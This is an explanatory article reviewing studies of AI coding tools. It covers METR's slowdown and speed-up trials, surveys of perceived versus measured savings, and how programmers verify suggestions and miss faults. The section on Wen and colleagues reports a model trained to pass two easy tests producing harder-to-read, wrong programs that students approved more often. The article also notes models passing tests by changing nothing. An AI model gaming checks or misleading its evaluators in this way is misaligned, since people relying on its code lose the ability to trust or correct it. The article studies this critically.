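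The programmers' mistake seems stranger because they had themselves recorded, task by task, the times that contradicted their impression. But to see the slowdown, they would have needed to compare the two sets of tasks, as METR did.

Participants also knew when they were using AI, which could have changed how they worked. They might have tried especially hard on the unaided tasks, though Newman points out that this extra effort should fade over the weeks and the slowdown showed no sign of fading. They might also have used AI too much because they were in an AI study, as some said they did. According to Newman, only 70 of the 246 tasks came from people who described their use of AI as normal. Those people slowed down less, but AI didn't speed them up either. METR also let participants choose the order of their tasks after the coin flip, so it can't rule out that they did the unaided ones when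 they were freshest.

The programmers may have done more with AI in the extra time. They wrote 47% more lines of code with it for each hour of forecast work, although line counts vary so much that this could be chance. But the slowdown was milder among those who said AI had led them to expand their tasks, and it should have been worst among them if larger tasks explained it. Reviewers did not seem to get cleaner code either. After review, the programmers spent an average of 15 minutes correcting work done with AI and 9 minutes correcting the rest, a difference that could also be chance.

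The objection that attracted the most attention was that participants lacked practice, since more than half had never used Cursor before the study. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison proposed that AI tools have a much steeper learning curve than people expect, and that METR had tested participants who were still learning. He noted that the one programmer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience had been faster with AI.

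Nate Rush, one of the trial's lead researchers, replied that earlier studies had found speed-ups among people with no more experience than the trial's participants. More than 90% of them had used language models before, and reviewers of the plan had considered prompting the skill that mattered. The data don't show much learning either. Leaving out each person's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and people who had used Cursor before slowed down about as much as those who hadn't.

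The evidence from the one fast expert has also weakened. After publication, a second participant told METR that they had misreported their experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours before the trial. That person was slower with AI, and including their tasks reduces the speed-up among the most experienced users from roughly 25% to roughly zero. Two people are too few to show whether experience with Cursor helps, and Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, which the trial couldn't test. He added that people who rely on AI for that long may get worse at working without it, which would make AI look more helpful than it is.

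Quentin Anthony, one of the four participants who sped up, thinks the difference lies in how people use the tools. The Decoder (2025) reported that he took 38% less time with AI. He thinks programmers call a language model a tool but treat it as a "magic bullet". It often seems about to solve the problem, so they keep going long after they should have stopped. He limits his time with a model, starts new chats often because long ones make the output less reliable, and chooses different models for different jobs. He also avoids using them for some kinds of low-level code they handle badly.

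Anthony's result is noisy because it rests on a handful of tasks, and he may have been lucky. But his explanation fits the recordings and the low acceptance rate. It also resembles what happened to the participant in the 2022 study who kept repairing a nearly correct pattern until the 20 minutes ran out. In both cases, programmers lose time on code that is close enough to right to be worth another try.

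Goedecke observes that nearly all the publicly named projects are libraries or compilers, which a lot of other software depends on. Their maintainers can't accept code that would be good enough for a start-up's internal dashboard. METR doesn't dispute this. Becker and colleagues write that their results are compatible with large speed-ups on small new projects or in unfamiliar code, and that they don't claim to have studied typical programmers.

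Lobentanzer uses the same contrast to explain why the web-server trial and METR's had such different results, arguing that AI does well on a short, self-contained task and badly in a large project full of unwritten rules. That is plausible, but the trials also differed in the tools, the programmers' experience and the pay. Peng and colleagues rewarded speed, whereas METR paid by the hour so that nobody would gain by cutting corners. Because of these differences, comparing the two trials cannot show how much of the gap is due to the task.

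The tools have changed since the study, so the 19% slowdown is not an estimate for those of late 2026. It applies to programmers who knew their projects thoroughly and used early-2025 tools. They did most of their tasks in February and March 2025, before the release of Claude 4 Opus, and Newman notes that none had taken up Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex agent, which were then very new. METR (2026) has since reported signs of a speed-up from a later trial, though it considers the data unreliable because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI.

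## Are programmers faster with the tools of 2026, and do they know?

METR began that later trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Fifty-seven experienced open-source programmers, ten of them from the first trial, contributed more than 800 tasks from 143 projects. As before, METR decided at random for each task whether the programmer could use AI. Agents such as Claude Code spread among open-source programmers during 2025.

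The ten returning participants took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new participants took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so these figures alone don't prove that AI saved anyone time. But they make a slowdown as large as the 19% of early 2025 unlikely for these programmers on the tasks they submitted. The change from 19% more time to 18% less is smaller than it looks, because the first figure covers all 16 original participants and the second only the ten who returned.

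METR thinks the true time savings were probably larger than the trial measured, mainly because the trial did not include some of the work and some of the programmers.

### The missing tasks

When METR surveyed the participants, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. Nobody knows what share of the tasks they held back. One participant avoided submitting any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

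Random assignment can't correct for this, because METR could assign only the tasks it received. Suppose a programmer has ten tasks, each of which takes an hour by hand. With AI, eight of them take 57 minutes each and the other two take 15 minutes each. AI cuts the total from 600 minutes to 486, a time change of −19%. If she keeps those last two tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find a change of −5% on the other eight.

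The argument depends on programmers having some idea of where AI helps. If she had only imagined the large savings on those two tasks, leaving the tasks out would not have lowered the estimate. Programmers do seem to have some idea, since in the first trial AI did relatively better on the tasks where they expected the most from it.

Withholding also affected the first trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant mentions keeping back tasks that felt too important or daunting to risk doing without AI. Large, open-ended new projects were also left out because they were hard to package for the study, though AI might have helped more with those. So both trials probably understate what AI did for their participants' work as a whole, the second probably by more.

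METR had trouble recruiting and keeping programmers because more of them refused to do half their work without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which gave people less reason to take part. Some who did join were less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If the abandoned tasks were the slow ones, the average time measured without AI was too short.

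Agents also make it harder to record how long a task takes. A programmer can set an agent to work on one task and do something else while it runs, and some participants struggled to say how long they had spent on each task. A trial that times tasks one by one may also miss much of the benefit of running several at once.

For these reasons METR calls its estimates a likely lower bound on the speed-up. The bound is not certain, because some participants said the quality of their work, or the number of tests and the amount of documentation they wrote, depended on whether they could use AI. This could make the savings look either too large or too small.

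METR has since tried a design that doesn't ask anyone to work without AI. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which everyone had eight hours of active work to speed up the same script for fine-tuning (training an existing model further). METR randomly assigned each person one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

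That is a large difference between two models available in the same year. The pilot had only one task, and because everyone used AI, it can't measure how much time AI saves overall. But the difference suggests that a figure for the tools of late 2025 may already be well out of date.

### Three times as fast, twice as valuable

Between February and April 2026, METR also surveyed 349 technical workers, about a quarter of them software engineers and more than a third academics or PhD students. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked in three ways how much more valuable respondents' work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

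Three times as fast is a time change of −67%. METR measured −18% for the returning participants, which is only 1.2 times as fast, and even the most favourable end of its interval is 1.6 times. This gap does not necessarily mean that the respondents were wrong, because "how much faster" has more than one correct answer once people change what they work on, as METR explained in a note of May 2026.

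In the note's first example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents and half writing pull requests. Each document or pull request takes an hour, so she finishes four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request but doesn't speed up documents. She still splits her day evenly, so she now finishes four documents and eight pull requests.

Her old day's work would now take six hours, so on her old tasks she is 8/6, or 1.33, times as fast. Her new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, so on her new tasks she is 12/8, or 1.5, times as fast. The rise in value lies somewhere between, depending on how much she wants the extra pull requests. METR illustrates this with the formula

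value = √(documents × pull requests)

which makes additional pull requests worth less and less if the number of documents stays the same. By this formula her value rises from 4 to 5.66, or 1.41 times.

In a second example, a pull request used to take five hours and AI cuts it to one. The three answers then move much further apart:

| | Pull requests 2× faster | Pull requests 5× faster |
|---|---|---|
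| Speed on old tasks | 1.33× | 1.67× |
| Value of work | 1.41× | 2.24× |
| Speed on new tasks | 1.50× | 3.00× |

The engineer in the second example could correctly report being three times as fast, though she would do her old job only 1.67 times as fast. METR thinks the tasks in its two trials fall somewhere between old and new work, because participants chose them without knowing whether they could use AI. A trial and a survey could therefore produce quite different numbers even if everyone judged their own speed perfectly.

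The difference is greatest for what METR calls "Cadillac tasks", which people do only because AI has made them quick. An academic might spend a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and do everything else at the usual speed. The week's work would have taken 0.9 + 30 × 0.1 = 3.9 weeks without AI. The academic can truthfully claim to be nearly four times as fast, but has gained little beyond a website that wasn't worth building before.

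The table places value between the two speeds, an order that assumes people know how much AI helps with each task and plan their time accordingly. Someone who overrates AI on some kind of task may do more of it and gain less than the table implies, or even lose. METR's first trial suggests this is a real possibility.

### How far to believe the survey

Different definitions of speed can explain why respondents reported more speed than value. But either answer could still be inaccurate, and METR found several reasons for doubt.

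Two of the value questions should have led to matching answers. One asked how many months respondents would have needed without AI to deliver work as valuable as last month's, and the other asked what fraction of that value they would have delivered in the same month without AI. Someone who answers "two months" to the first should answer "half" to the second. The answers differed by more than METR expected, so respondents don't seem to have had a firm number in mind.

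METR's own staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group it examined. They may have corrected their estimates because they knew about the first trial, or overcorrected them. Their work may also differ from other people's, or give them less room to switch to tasks where AI helps most. METR weakly favours the first explanation but has no evidence that settles the question.

METR also looked closely at the seven people who answered "ten times" or more to at least two of the value questions. Only two had published work that METR could inspect, and it was confident that both had overstated the change. It doubted two others because their descriptions didn't match its sense of what agents could do. A fifth seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of work, though METR thought the gain was more in quantity than in value. The last two gave too little information to judge.

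We can infer little about the median respondent from seven extreme answers, because exaggerated answers naturally fall at the top of the range. Outsiders also can't see valuable work that a company keeps private. A bigger worry about the median is that the respondents may be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and those with strong views about AI may have been the most eager to reply.

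METR also tried using a model's estimates in place of programmers' guesses. It collected 5,305 records of Claude Code sessions from seven of its technical staff in January 2026, and had GPT-5 estimate how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. It compared this with the time the staff had spent, counting every ten-minute period in which they typed at least one message. By this method, AI made the seven between 1.5 and 13 times as fast on the work they gave it.

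METR treats these figures as a rough upper limit because the staff used Claude Code where they expected it to help, and some of the work consisted of Cadillac tasks. Time also stopped being counted when nobody typed for a while, so a person who watched an agent work for half an hour might be recorded as spending only ten minutes. The person with the highest figure usually ran more than two agents at once, while the others mostly ran one.

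When METR asked several of the seven how much faster Claude Code had made them on particular days, all of them gave lower figures than GPT-5's. GPT-5's figures are also estimates, so this doesn't establish a reversal of the first trial, in which programmers claimed a larger speedup than was measured. METR had compared GPT-5's estimates of how long work would take with 34 estimates by people, and GPT-5's were longer in most cases. Neither set of estimates was based on someone doing the work without AI.

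### What company records show

Companies can count what thousands of programmers produce without asking them to volunteer tasks. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) studied Microsoft between January and April 2026, when its engineers were starting to use Claude Code and Copilot CLI. Programmers run both agents by typing in a text window, outside the code editor.

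The researchers studied active engineers who used either agent in the second week of January. They estimated how many pull requests these engineers would have merged without the agents, using 15 months of earlier data and the output of colleagues who never used the agents. The engineers merged 24% more than this estimate, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain was still 20% in March and April, so it wasn't just initial enthusiasm. As a check, the researchers applied the same method to October 2025, before the rollout, and found no effect.

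If the engineers worked the same hours and their pull requests stayed the same size, 24% more pull requests means 19% less time on each (1/1.24 − 1). That is close to METR's −18%, but the agreement may be a coincidence. Nobody measured the engineers' hours, and agents may encourage people to submit work in smaller pieces. The engineers also chose to use the agents, and whatever prompted them to start, such as a new project, could have raised their output too. On the other hand, Microsoft's engineers had used Copilot in their editors for years, so the 24% is only what the new agents added to any gain from Copilot.

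Engineers merged 25% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without an agent, but only 11% more in weeks with Claude Code. Public comparisons in early 2026 generally rated Claude Code as the better agent, so programmers may not know which tools help them most. However, engineers may have used the two agents for different kinds of work, and Copilot CLI may suit Microsoft's projects particularly well because Microsoft owns its maker, GitHub. All three researchers work for Microsoft.

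Experiments that assign the tools at random avoid bias from who chooses to use them. Murphy-Hill and colleagues note that such experiments gave mixed results with earlier tools. In 2024, Cui and colleagues reported no significant change in merged pull requests in field experiments at Microsoft and Accenture. Their 2025 paper, which covers three experiments, reported a significant rise.

More pull requests don't necessarily mean more software. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compares firms that adopted AI at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 firms. Assistants and agents both made coding more productive, but the firms' software output did not rise to match. For agents, the researchers attributed this to a bottleneck in code review. A programmer may therefore be right that she writes code much faster, while her employer can release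 only a little more.

Heavy use isn't a good sign of high output either. In *The AI Era's Lines of Code?*, Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues (2026) followed 404 engineers at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, for five weeks in the summer of 2026. They compared the number of tokens each engineer's agents processed with the number of commits (sets of changes saved to a project's history). In a week when an engineer used twice as many tokens as usual, the engineer's commits rose by only about 10%.

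### What do people report when they report a saving?

JetBrains also ran an anonymous survey in the same period. In 91% of evaluations by technical staff, the respondent said a coding agent had saved them time in the past week, and the median saving was ten hours. Engineers at the bank BNY Mellon reported far smaller savings from Copilot. *Beyond the Commit* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) analyses answers from 2,898 of them. Of these, 86% were satisfied or very satisfied with the tool, but about 60% said it saved them less than an hour a week.

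In a 40-hour week, saving one hour is a saving of about 2% of the work. Saving ten hours means doing work that would otherwise have taken 50 hours, which is 1.25 times as fast. If the "three times as fast" in the METR survey applied to the whole week, programmers would be doing 120 hours of work in 40, a saving of 80 hours.

The people and the tools differed, so the savings must have differed too, but probably not by a factor of 80. Part of the spread may come from the answers each survey allowed. The highest answer engineers at BNY Mellon could choose was "2+ hours per week", so someone who had saved ten hours couldn't say so, and the options may have made two hours seem like a lot. METR's respondents could write any multiple.

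Changes over time are just as hard to interpret. In a yearly survey by the software company Atlassian, the share of developers who reported saving ten or more hours a week fell from 68% to 26% in a year, according to InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026). In the METR survey, however, the median respondent's estimate of the gain in value rose from 1.3 times for March 2025 to 2 times for March 2026. The tools improved so much in that year that they are unlikely to have saved people less time at the end of it. More likely, the two surveys reached different people, or Atlassian's respondents had stopped counting some of the help they took for granted.

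Satisfaction and reported time savings are only loosely connected. At BNY Mellon the correlation between them was 0.34, so one explains about 12% of the variation in the other. Nearly 400 engineers were very satisfied despite reporting savings of no more than about half an hour a week, while over 100 reported saving two hours or more but were neutral or dissatisfied. A company that surveys only satisfaction will learn little about how much time its programmers save, or even how much they think they save.

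Programmers who accept more of an assistant's suggestions report being more productive, according to several studies that Murphy-Hill and colleagues cite, including *Productivity assessment of neural code completion* (Ziegler and colleagues, 2022). It makes sense that a tool feels useful when it often suggests code the programmer wants to keep. But acceptance measures reliance, and a programmer can spend longer fixing an accepted suggestion than she would have spent writing the code herself.

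The JetBrains answers offer a clue to what people count as saved time. Respondents who used an agent only for coding reported a median saving of three hours a week, while those who also used it for at least two other activities, such as research or planning, reported a median of ten. Respondents also reported larger savings if they thought the work would otherwise have involved more colleagues. After Agarwal and colleagues accounted for these factors, using an agent for coding had no clear connection with the reported hours saved.

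Many respondents also described work they had done only because the agent existed, such as fixing a bug in a system they knew nothing about. Of 44 such descriptions, only one was of work that the respondent said would have happened anyway, but more slowly. For the others, "hours saved" can only mean the time the work would have taken without the agent, even though the person wouldn't have done it. In METR's terms, this is speed on new tasks, and people can report it honestly while delivering little more of their usual work. When asked what kind of value the week's tasks had created, 59% of respondents chose experiments and learning that hadn't yet brought tangible benefit.

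The survey was anonymous, so the researchers couldn't match anyone's reported hours to their commits to check whether the people who claimed to save the most time also produced the most.

### Perceived and measured results in the literature

In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026) reviewed 45 papers and reports on AI assistants and developer productivity. From the 27 that studied productivity explicitly, they extracted 167 results and recorded whether each favoured AI:

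| Type of result | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived (90 results) | 71% | 17% | 7% | 6% |
| Objective (77 results) | 55% | 30% | 14% | 1% |

Perceptions were 16 or 17 percentage points more favourable than measurements. A statistical test showed that the difference was unlikely to be due to chance, but Wittig and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because many of the results came from the same papers.

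The gap between perceived and objective results doesn't necessarily mean that programmers overestimate the tools. The two kinds of results mostly concern different people doing different work, and often different outcomes, such as ease and the number of bugs. The reviewers' method of classifying results may also have widened the gap. They counted a statistically tested result as positive only if it was significant, but when a study reported what proportion of people gave each answer, they counted the result as positive if positive answers were clearly the most common. A small real benefit could meet the second standard but not the first.

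Some questionnaires make it hard to report harm. A programmer who disagrees with the statement "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may mean that the tool made no difference or that it slowed her down, and researchers can't tell which.

The reviewers also found eight results about the quality of the assistants themselves, mostly comments on accuracy, and five of them were negative. Programmers can evidently believe a tool makes them faster while complaining that its output is often wrong.

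### Both measures from the same people

To show that programmers misjudge their speed, researchers need to time them and ask them about their speed on the same work. METR knows of only one study that has done both for the same people and the same quantity, its own trial of early 2025. Most other comparable experiments date from 2024 or earlier, while most of the relevant surveys date from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better. Comparing these surveys with the earlier experiments therefore confuses errors in programmers' judgment with improvements in the tools.

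A gap between the felt and measured effects of current tools is plausible but not established, though it would be surprising if it had disappeared. Respondents to the METR survey put the gain for March 2025 at 1.3 times, close to what participants in the first trial felt (20% less time, or 1.25 times as fast) when they were in fact slower. Better models don't make it easier for programmers to judge how long a job would have taken without them, and running agents in parallel probably makes it harder.

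But programmers could still be faster with AI even if they continue to overestimate the speed-up. In the first trial, participants felt 1.25 times as fast with AI but were 0.84 times as fast, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. If the people who now report working three times as fast are wrong by the same factor, they are still working twice as fast. Nobody knows whether the factor has stayed the same, and it came from only 16 people working on unusually demanding projects.

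METR hopes to repeat its survey with the same respondents, whose median forecast for March 2027 is a gain in value of 2.5 times. A repeat would show whether their later impressions match their forecasts. Researchers would still have to time the programmers to learn whether either is right, and fewer programmers each year are willing to work without AI for half of the experiment.

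## How do programmers check a suggestion, and how often do they catch errors?

How a programmer decides whether to use an assistant's suggestion depends largely on whether she already had the code in mind.

For *Grounded Copilot*, Barke, James and Polikarpova watched 20 programmers, 15 of them from universities, use Copilot for 20 to 40 minutes on tasks such as completing a chat program or plotting a series of numbers. The participants talked through what they were doing, and the researchers sorted their behaviour into two modes. In acceleration, the programmer knows what code she wants next and uses Copilot to type it faster. In exploration, she doesn't know how to proceed and uses Copilot to find out. People switched between the two within a single task. Their mode depended mostly on whether they had broken the problem into small steps they understood. One participant who wasn't comfortable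 with Python could still accelerate because they knew the algorithm.

### Checking with and without a picture in mind

Programmers check suggestions quickly during acceleration. Participants looked for the function names, variable names and loops they expected, which the researchers call "pattern matching". One rejected a suggestion on sight because it used a loop and they wanted a function that calls itself. Another dismissed a 16-line suggestion after four seconds.

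Comparing a suggestion with the code the programmer already had in mind is quick, but it is a real check because that expectation didn't come from Copilot. It is less likely to catch an error in code that closely resembles what the programmer expected. When Copilot suggested a call to `handshake()` in a project where the function was named `do_dh_handshake()`, the participant looked up the name and corrected it. Compiling or running the program usually exposes a wrong name, but it may not expose a wrong comparison sign.

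In exploration, participants read the code line by line, ran it or looked up the documentation. Some relied on a type checker, a tool that finds mistakes such as passing text where a function needs a number. One person writing in Rust never ran the program, trusting the type checker to catch problems. But a type checker doesn't check whether the code solves the right problem, so it would accept the leap-year rule that gets 1900 wrong.

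Some participants also checked whether alternative suggestions agreed. Copilot could show up to ten in a separate pane, and one participant, who had never used a particular networking library, felt confident about a function call because it appeared in several of them. The repetition shows that the model is likely to generate that call, but because all the suggestions come from the same model, they can easily contain the same mistake.

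Participants spent a total of 249 minutes in exploration and 105 in acceleration. Programmers who are exploring check suggestions more slowly and carefully, but they have less to check them against. In one session, Copilot's code opened a file for reading only, so the program failed when it tried to write to it. The participant couldn't find the cause, spent a long time adding code for an unrelated operation, and never finished the task.

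### Accept now, check later

In *Reading Between the Lines*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2022) measured how long checking takes by asking programmers to label their own work. They recruited 21 people at Microsoft, 11 of whom had never used Copilot, and gave each a task of about 20 minutes. Right afterwards, the participants watched a recording of their screen, cut into segments wherever Copilot had shown a suggestion or they had responded to one. They labelled each segment with one of 12 activities, such as writing new code, waiting for a suggestion or verifying one.

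Programmers spent 22.4% of the average session verifying suggestions, more than on any other activity, and 14% writing new code. They spent just over half the time on activities that existed only because of Copilot, including verifying suggestions, editing them and writing prompts.

Participants still spent little time verifying each suggestion. Sessions averaged about 12 minutes, of which verification took roughly 2 minutes and 45 seconds. Participants saw about 49 suggestions each and accepted about 17, so they spent an average of at most ten seconds verifying each accepted suggestion, even assuming they spent no time on those they rejected. The suggestions were mostly short, averaging around 70 characters, and participants labelled testing and debugging separately from verification.

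Some participants in the 2022 Copilot study sometimes accepted a suggestion before they had properly checked it, and they labelled 61 segments this way. These suggestions weren't noticeably longer than the ones they checked first, so length doesn't explain it. One reason the researchers give is that Copilot showed its suggestions in plain grey, and accepting one turned on the coloured highlighting that makes code easier to read. Another is that Copilot often suggested one line at a time, and a line might use a function that Copilot would only write several suggestions later, so a programmer couldn't judge the line until she had seen the rest.

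Deferring a check can be sensible, but it often leaves editing to do. Participants later edited 53% of the suggestions they accepted before checking, compared with 18% of those they checked first. In about half of the deferred cases, they checked the suggestion immediately after accepting it. In the rest, they did something else first and could forget to check.

Acceptance is also harder to use as a measure of reliance because some programmers accept code in order to read it, and may delete it a minute later. Mozannar and colleagues suggest counting the suggestions still in the program after, say, ten minutes.

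The programmers at Microsoft made no changes to 82% of the suggestions they had checked in advance, but surveys suggest that programmers change more of what they get. Weisz, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Use and Impact of an AI Code Assistant*, surveyed 669 users of IBM's assistant, and only 2% to 4% reported using its output unmodified, depending on the kind of output. In *Model-Assisted and Human-Guided* (2025), 83% of software professionals said they treat generated code as a reference and modify it, though 36% also said they paste it in directly. Much of the difference probably comes from the kind of output people had in mind, since a single completed line often needs no change, while a long answer from a chatbot usually does. People may also be more likely to remember code they had to fix than code they accepted as it was.

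### Looking for faults that are there

Neither study of Copilot sessions can show how many faults programmers missed, because measuring that requires code with known faults. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, wrote prompts that led Copilot to introduce 12 faults into three small Java programs, then asked 28 people, mostly students, to check and repair the code. In a program for managing a zoo, for example, the code for creating a lion gave it feathers.

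Participants had 20 minutes for each program. They could use Copilot but not the web, and an eye tracker recorded where they looked on the screen. Their gaze often moved between the code and its comments, which had served as the prompts. They seem to have been comparing the request with Copilot's code. They also ran the programs and looked at the output far more often than they used a debugger, which lets a programmer stop a program partway and inspect it. When code had many errors, some participants deleted it and started again.

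The researchers told half the participants that Copilot had written the code. This group repaired 58% of the faults, and the other group repaired 45%. Of the 14 people who weren't told, 11 said afterwards that they hadn't realised Copilot wrote it. Those who knew fixed their eyes on the screen for longer and reported more effort, so the warning may have helped by making them look harder. The difference in repairs could be chance, since its p-value was 0.04 and the researchers made many comparisons. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), a later eye-tracking experiment, presented some human-written code to reviewers as machine-written. As its title suggests, they scrutinised that code no differently but spent more time on it.

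Even the participants who knew where the code came from left 42% of the faults in place, although their only task was to look for them. They may have noticed some of those faults but failed to fix them in time.

### How often is the judgement right?

Two other experiments examine judging separately from repairing. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026), 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are statements in a program about what must be true at a given point, such as that a list is in order. An assertion is much shorter than a program, but programmers have to understand the code it describes to judge it.

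Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked ten students with Python experience to judge whole programs that a model had written to solve difficult puzzles. The students had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. They earned $9 for a correct verdict given with full confidence and $1 for a wrong one. They judged programs from the same model before and after an extra stage of training.

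| Study | Who judged | Faults missed | Good code rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tang and colleagues, code labelled as Copilot's | 14 people, mostly students | 42% (not repaired) | – |
| Tang and colleagues, code not labelled | 14 people, mostly students | 55% (not repaired) | – |
| *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* | 86 Python programmers | 51% | 26% |
| Wen and colleagues, before extra training | 10 students | 30% | roughly 35% |
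| Wen and colleagues, after extra training | 10 students | 48% | roughly 40% |

The last two figures in the right-hand column are estimates based on the students' overall error rates of 31% and 46%, assuming about 35% of the programs were correct. In both estimates, "unsure" counts as a rejection.

The assertion figures show how little such a check can achieve. Suppose an assistant writes 100 assertions and 90 of them are right. Programmers with these error rates would accept 67 of the right ones and 5 of the wrong ones. About 7% of what they accepted would be wrong, compared with 10% if they had accepted everything. They would reject 28, of which 23 were right. If the assistant improved until 99 of the 100 were right and the programmers' error rates stayed the same, about 98% of the assertions they rejected would be right.

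The programmers were about equally confident when they judged correct and incorrect assertions, so they could not use their confidence to spot errors. Poor explanations lowered the odds of a correct judgement by 42% and also made the programmers more confident.

These results may not apply to everyday work. None of the experiments had professionals judge code from current models in projects they knew well, with their usual tests and as much time as they wanted. Professionals working under those conditions would probably judge the code more accurately. But the participants knew that judging the code was their whole task, while programmers at work have other things to finish.

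### A model trained to pass simple tests

For the extra training in their experiment, Wen and colleagues used a version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a model that continues text into a useful assistant. Usually, people rate the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and developers then train the first model to produce answers that the second one rates highly. But people may rate an answer by how good it looks. If they can't see a fault, the training rewards answers with that kind of fault as much as correct ones.

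The researchers had too few human ratings of programs to train the model, so they used a substitute based on how people judged programs in a pilot study. Those people had mainly run a few simple tests, 2.4 per program on average. Each puzzle came with an average of 34 tests, and the researchers rewarded the model whenever its program passed the two simplest. This rule agreed with human verdicts almost as closely as two people agreed with each other.

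After the training, the model's programs were hardly more likely to be correct, but the students approved 14 percentage points more of them. Nine of the ten students made more errors than before. They spent slightly longer on each program (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so carelessness doesn't explain the errors. The programs had become harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so the students depended more on testing. In one case, the earlier model's program passed 58% of the full set of tests but failed the first test a student tried. The trained model's program passed only 27% of the full set but passed every test the student wrote.

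Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the experiment's code and published their objections in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (2025). The original study also had models answer questions about stories, and they found that the training setup for this part had cut off most of each story. The model usually couldn't have known the answer, so it could learn little except how to sound persuasive. When they reran one version of this part with the full stories and a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72% and the misleading behaviour disappeared.

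The programming part had a milder form of the same problem. The setup cut off about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited the length of the answers, which may have encouraged dense code. Chandna and colleagues didn't rerun that training or repeat any of the tests on people. They accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead, but only doubt that this experiment shows how strong the effect is in practice.

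Their criticism weakens the claim that ordinary training makes models misleading, but it has much less bearing on what the experiment shows about people. Regardless of how the programs were produced, the students looked at wrong code for nine minutes, ran it, and approved nearly half of it. A model that Wen and colleagues rewarded for real correctness misled people far less often, so the problem was rewarding the model for passing two easy tests.

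### A function that passes the obvious tests

Suppose a programmer is writing a booking system for a meeting room and asks for a function that detects clashes. The assistant suggests:

```python
def clashes(start, end, new_start, new_end):
    return start < new_start < end or start < new_end < end
```

In words, a new booking clashes with an existing one if it starts or ends while the existing one is under way. That sounds right, and she tries it out:

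| Existing booking | New booking | Should clash? | Function's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00–11:00 | 10:00–12:00 | Yes | Yes |
| 9:00–10:00 | 11:00–12:00 | No | No |
| 9:00–10:00 | 10:00–11:00 | No | No |
| 9:00–10:00 | 9:00–10:00 | Yes | **No** |

Most people would try the first two tests, and a careful programmer might add the third, for back-to-back bookings. All three pass. The fourth fails because a booking for exactly the same hour neither starts nor ends strictly between 9:00 and 10:00. The function misses every clash in which the new booking covers the whole of the existing one. If the room is available only in fixed one-hour slots, every clash is of this kind, so the function will never detect one.

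A correct version is `start < new_end and new_start < end`, which is true when each booking begins before the other ends. It is shorter, but most readers would need longer to see that it works. Someone who judged by appearance might well accept the faulty line and reject the correct one.

### Why faults get past a reader

Sloppy style in a person's code can be a sign of sloppy thinking, but a model's faulty code usually looks competent, with clear names and tidy logic. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, 11 of the 28 participants praised the style or readability of Copilot's code, even though it contained many faults.

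The model's own probabilities are a poor guide to whether code is correct, too. *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) averaged the probabilities that models gave to each token they wrote, and the average was typically above 0.90 for both correct and incorrect programs. On an extended version of the 164 problems OpenAI had used to test Codex, the two averages differed by only about 0.01. A high probability means roughly that the code is what one would expect at that point, and programmers who judge code by whether it looks normal rely on much the same evidence.

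The reader also lacks the author's plan. A programmer who writes a clash detector by hand has to work out what a clash is, and may think of identical bookings along the way, but if she reads a finished one, she starts from its definition and has to notice what it leaves out. If a colleague wrote the code, she can ask why a line is there, but as a participant in the eye-tracking study pointed out, she doesn't know how Copilot arrived at its code. A chat assistant will offer an explanation, which here might be the plausible sentence about starting or ending during an existing booking.

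Programmers tend to assume that the code they read was written that way for a reason. For one puzzle, Copilot had copied the numbers 1, 2 and 3 from the example answer into the program. They confused a participant, who at first thought they had some special meaning. *I Would Have Written My Code Differently* (2025) reports that beginners struggle to understand generated code, and that even experienced programmers find other people's code harder to follow than their own.

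Running tests avoids judging code by how it looks, but the person choosing the test cases may make the same assumption that is built into the code. Someone who imagines a clash as two bookings that partly overlap will test for that. The function above misses 38% of all clashing pairs of whole-hour bookings between 9:00 and 17:00, so a few such pairs picked at random would probably expose the fault, but pairs chosen to illustrate a clash might not.

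Larger sets of tests also miss errors. In *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026), researchers had models redo 212 changes that people had made to open-source projects, ran the projects' tests, and then inspected the results by hand. Some of the changes that passed were wrong. In some cases the model had changed nothing, so tests of the program's existing behavior would still pass.

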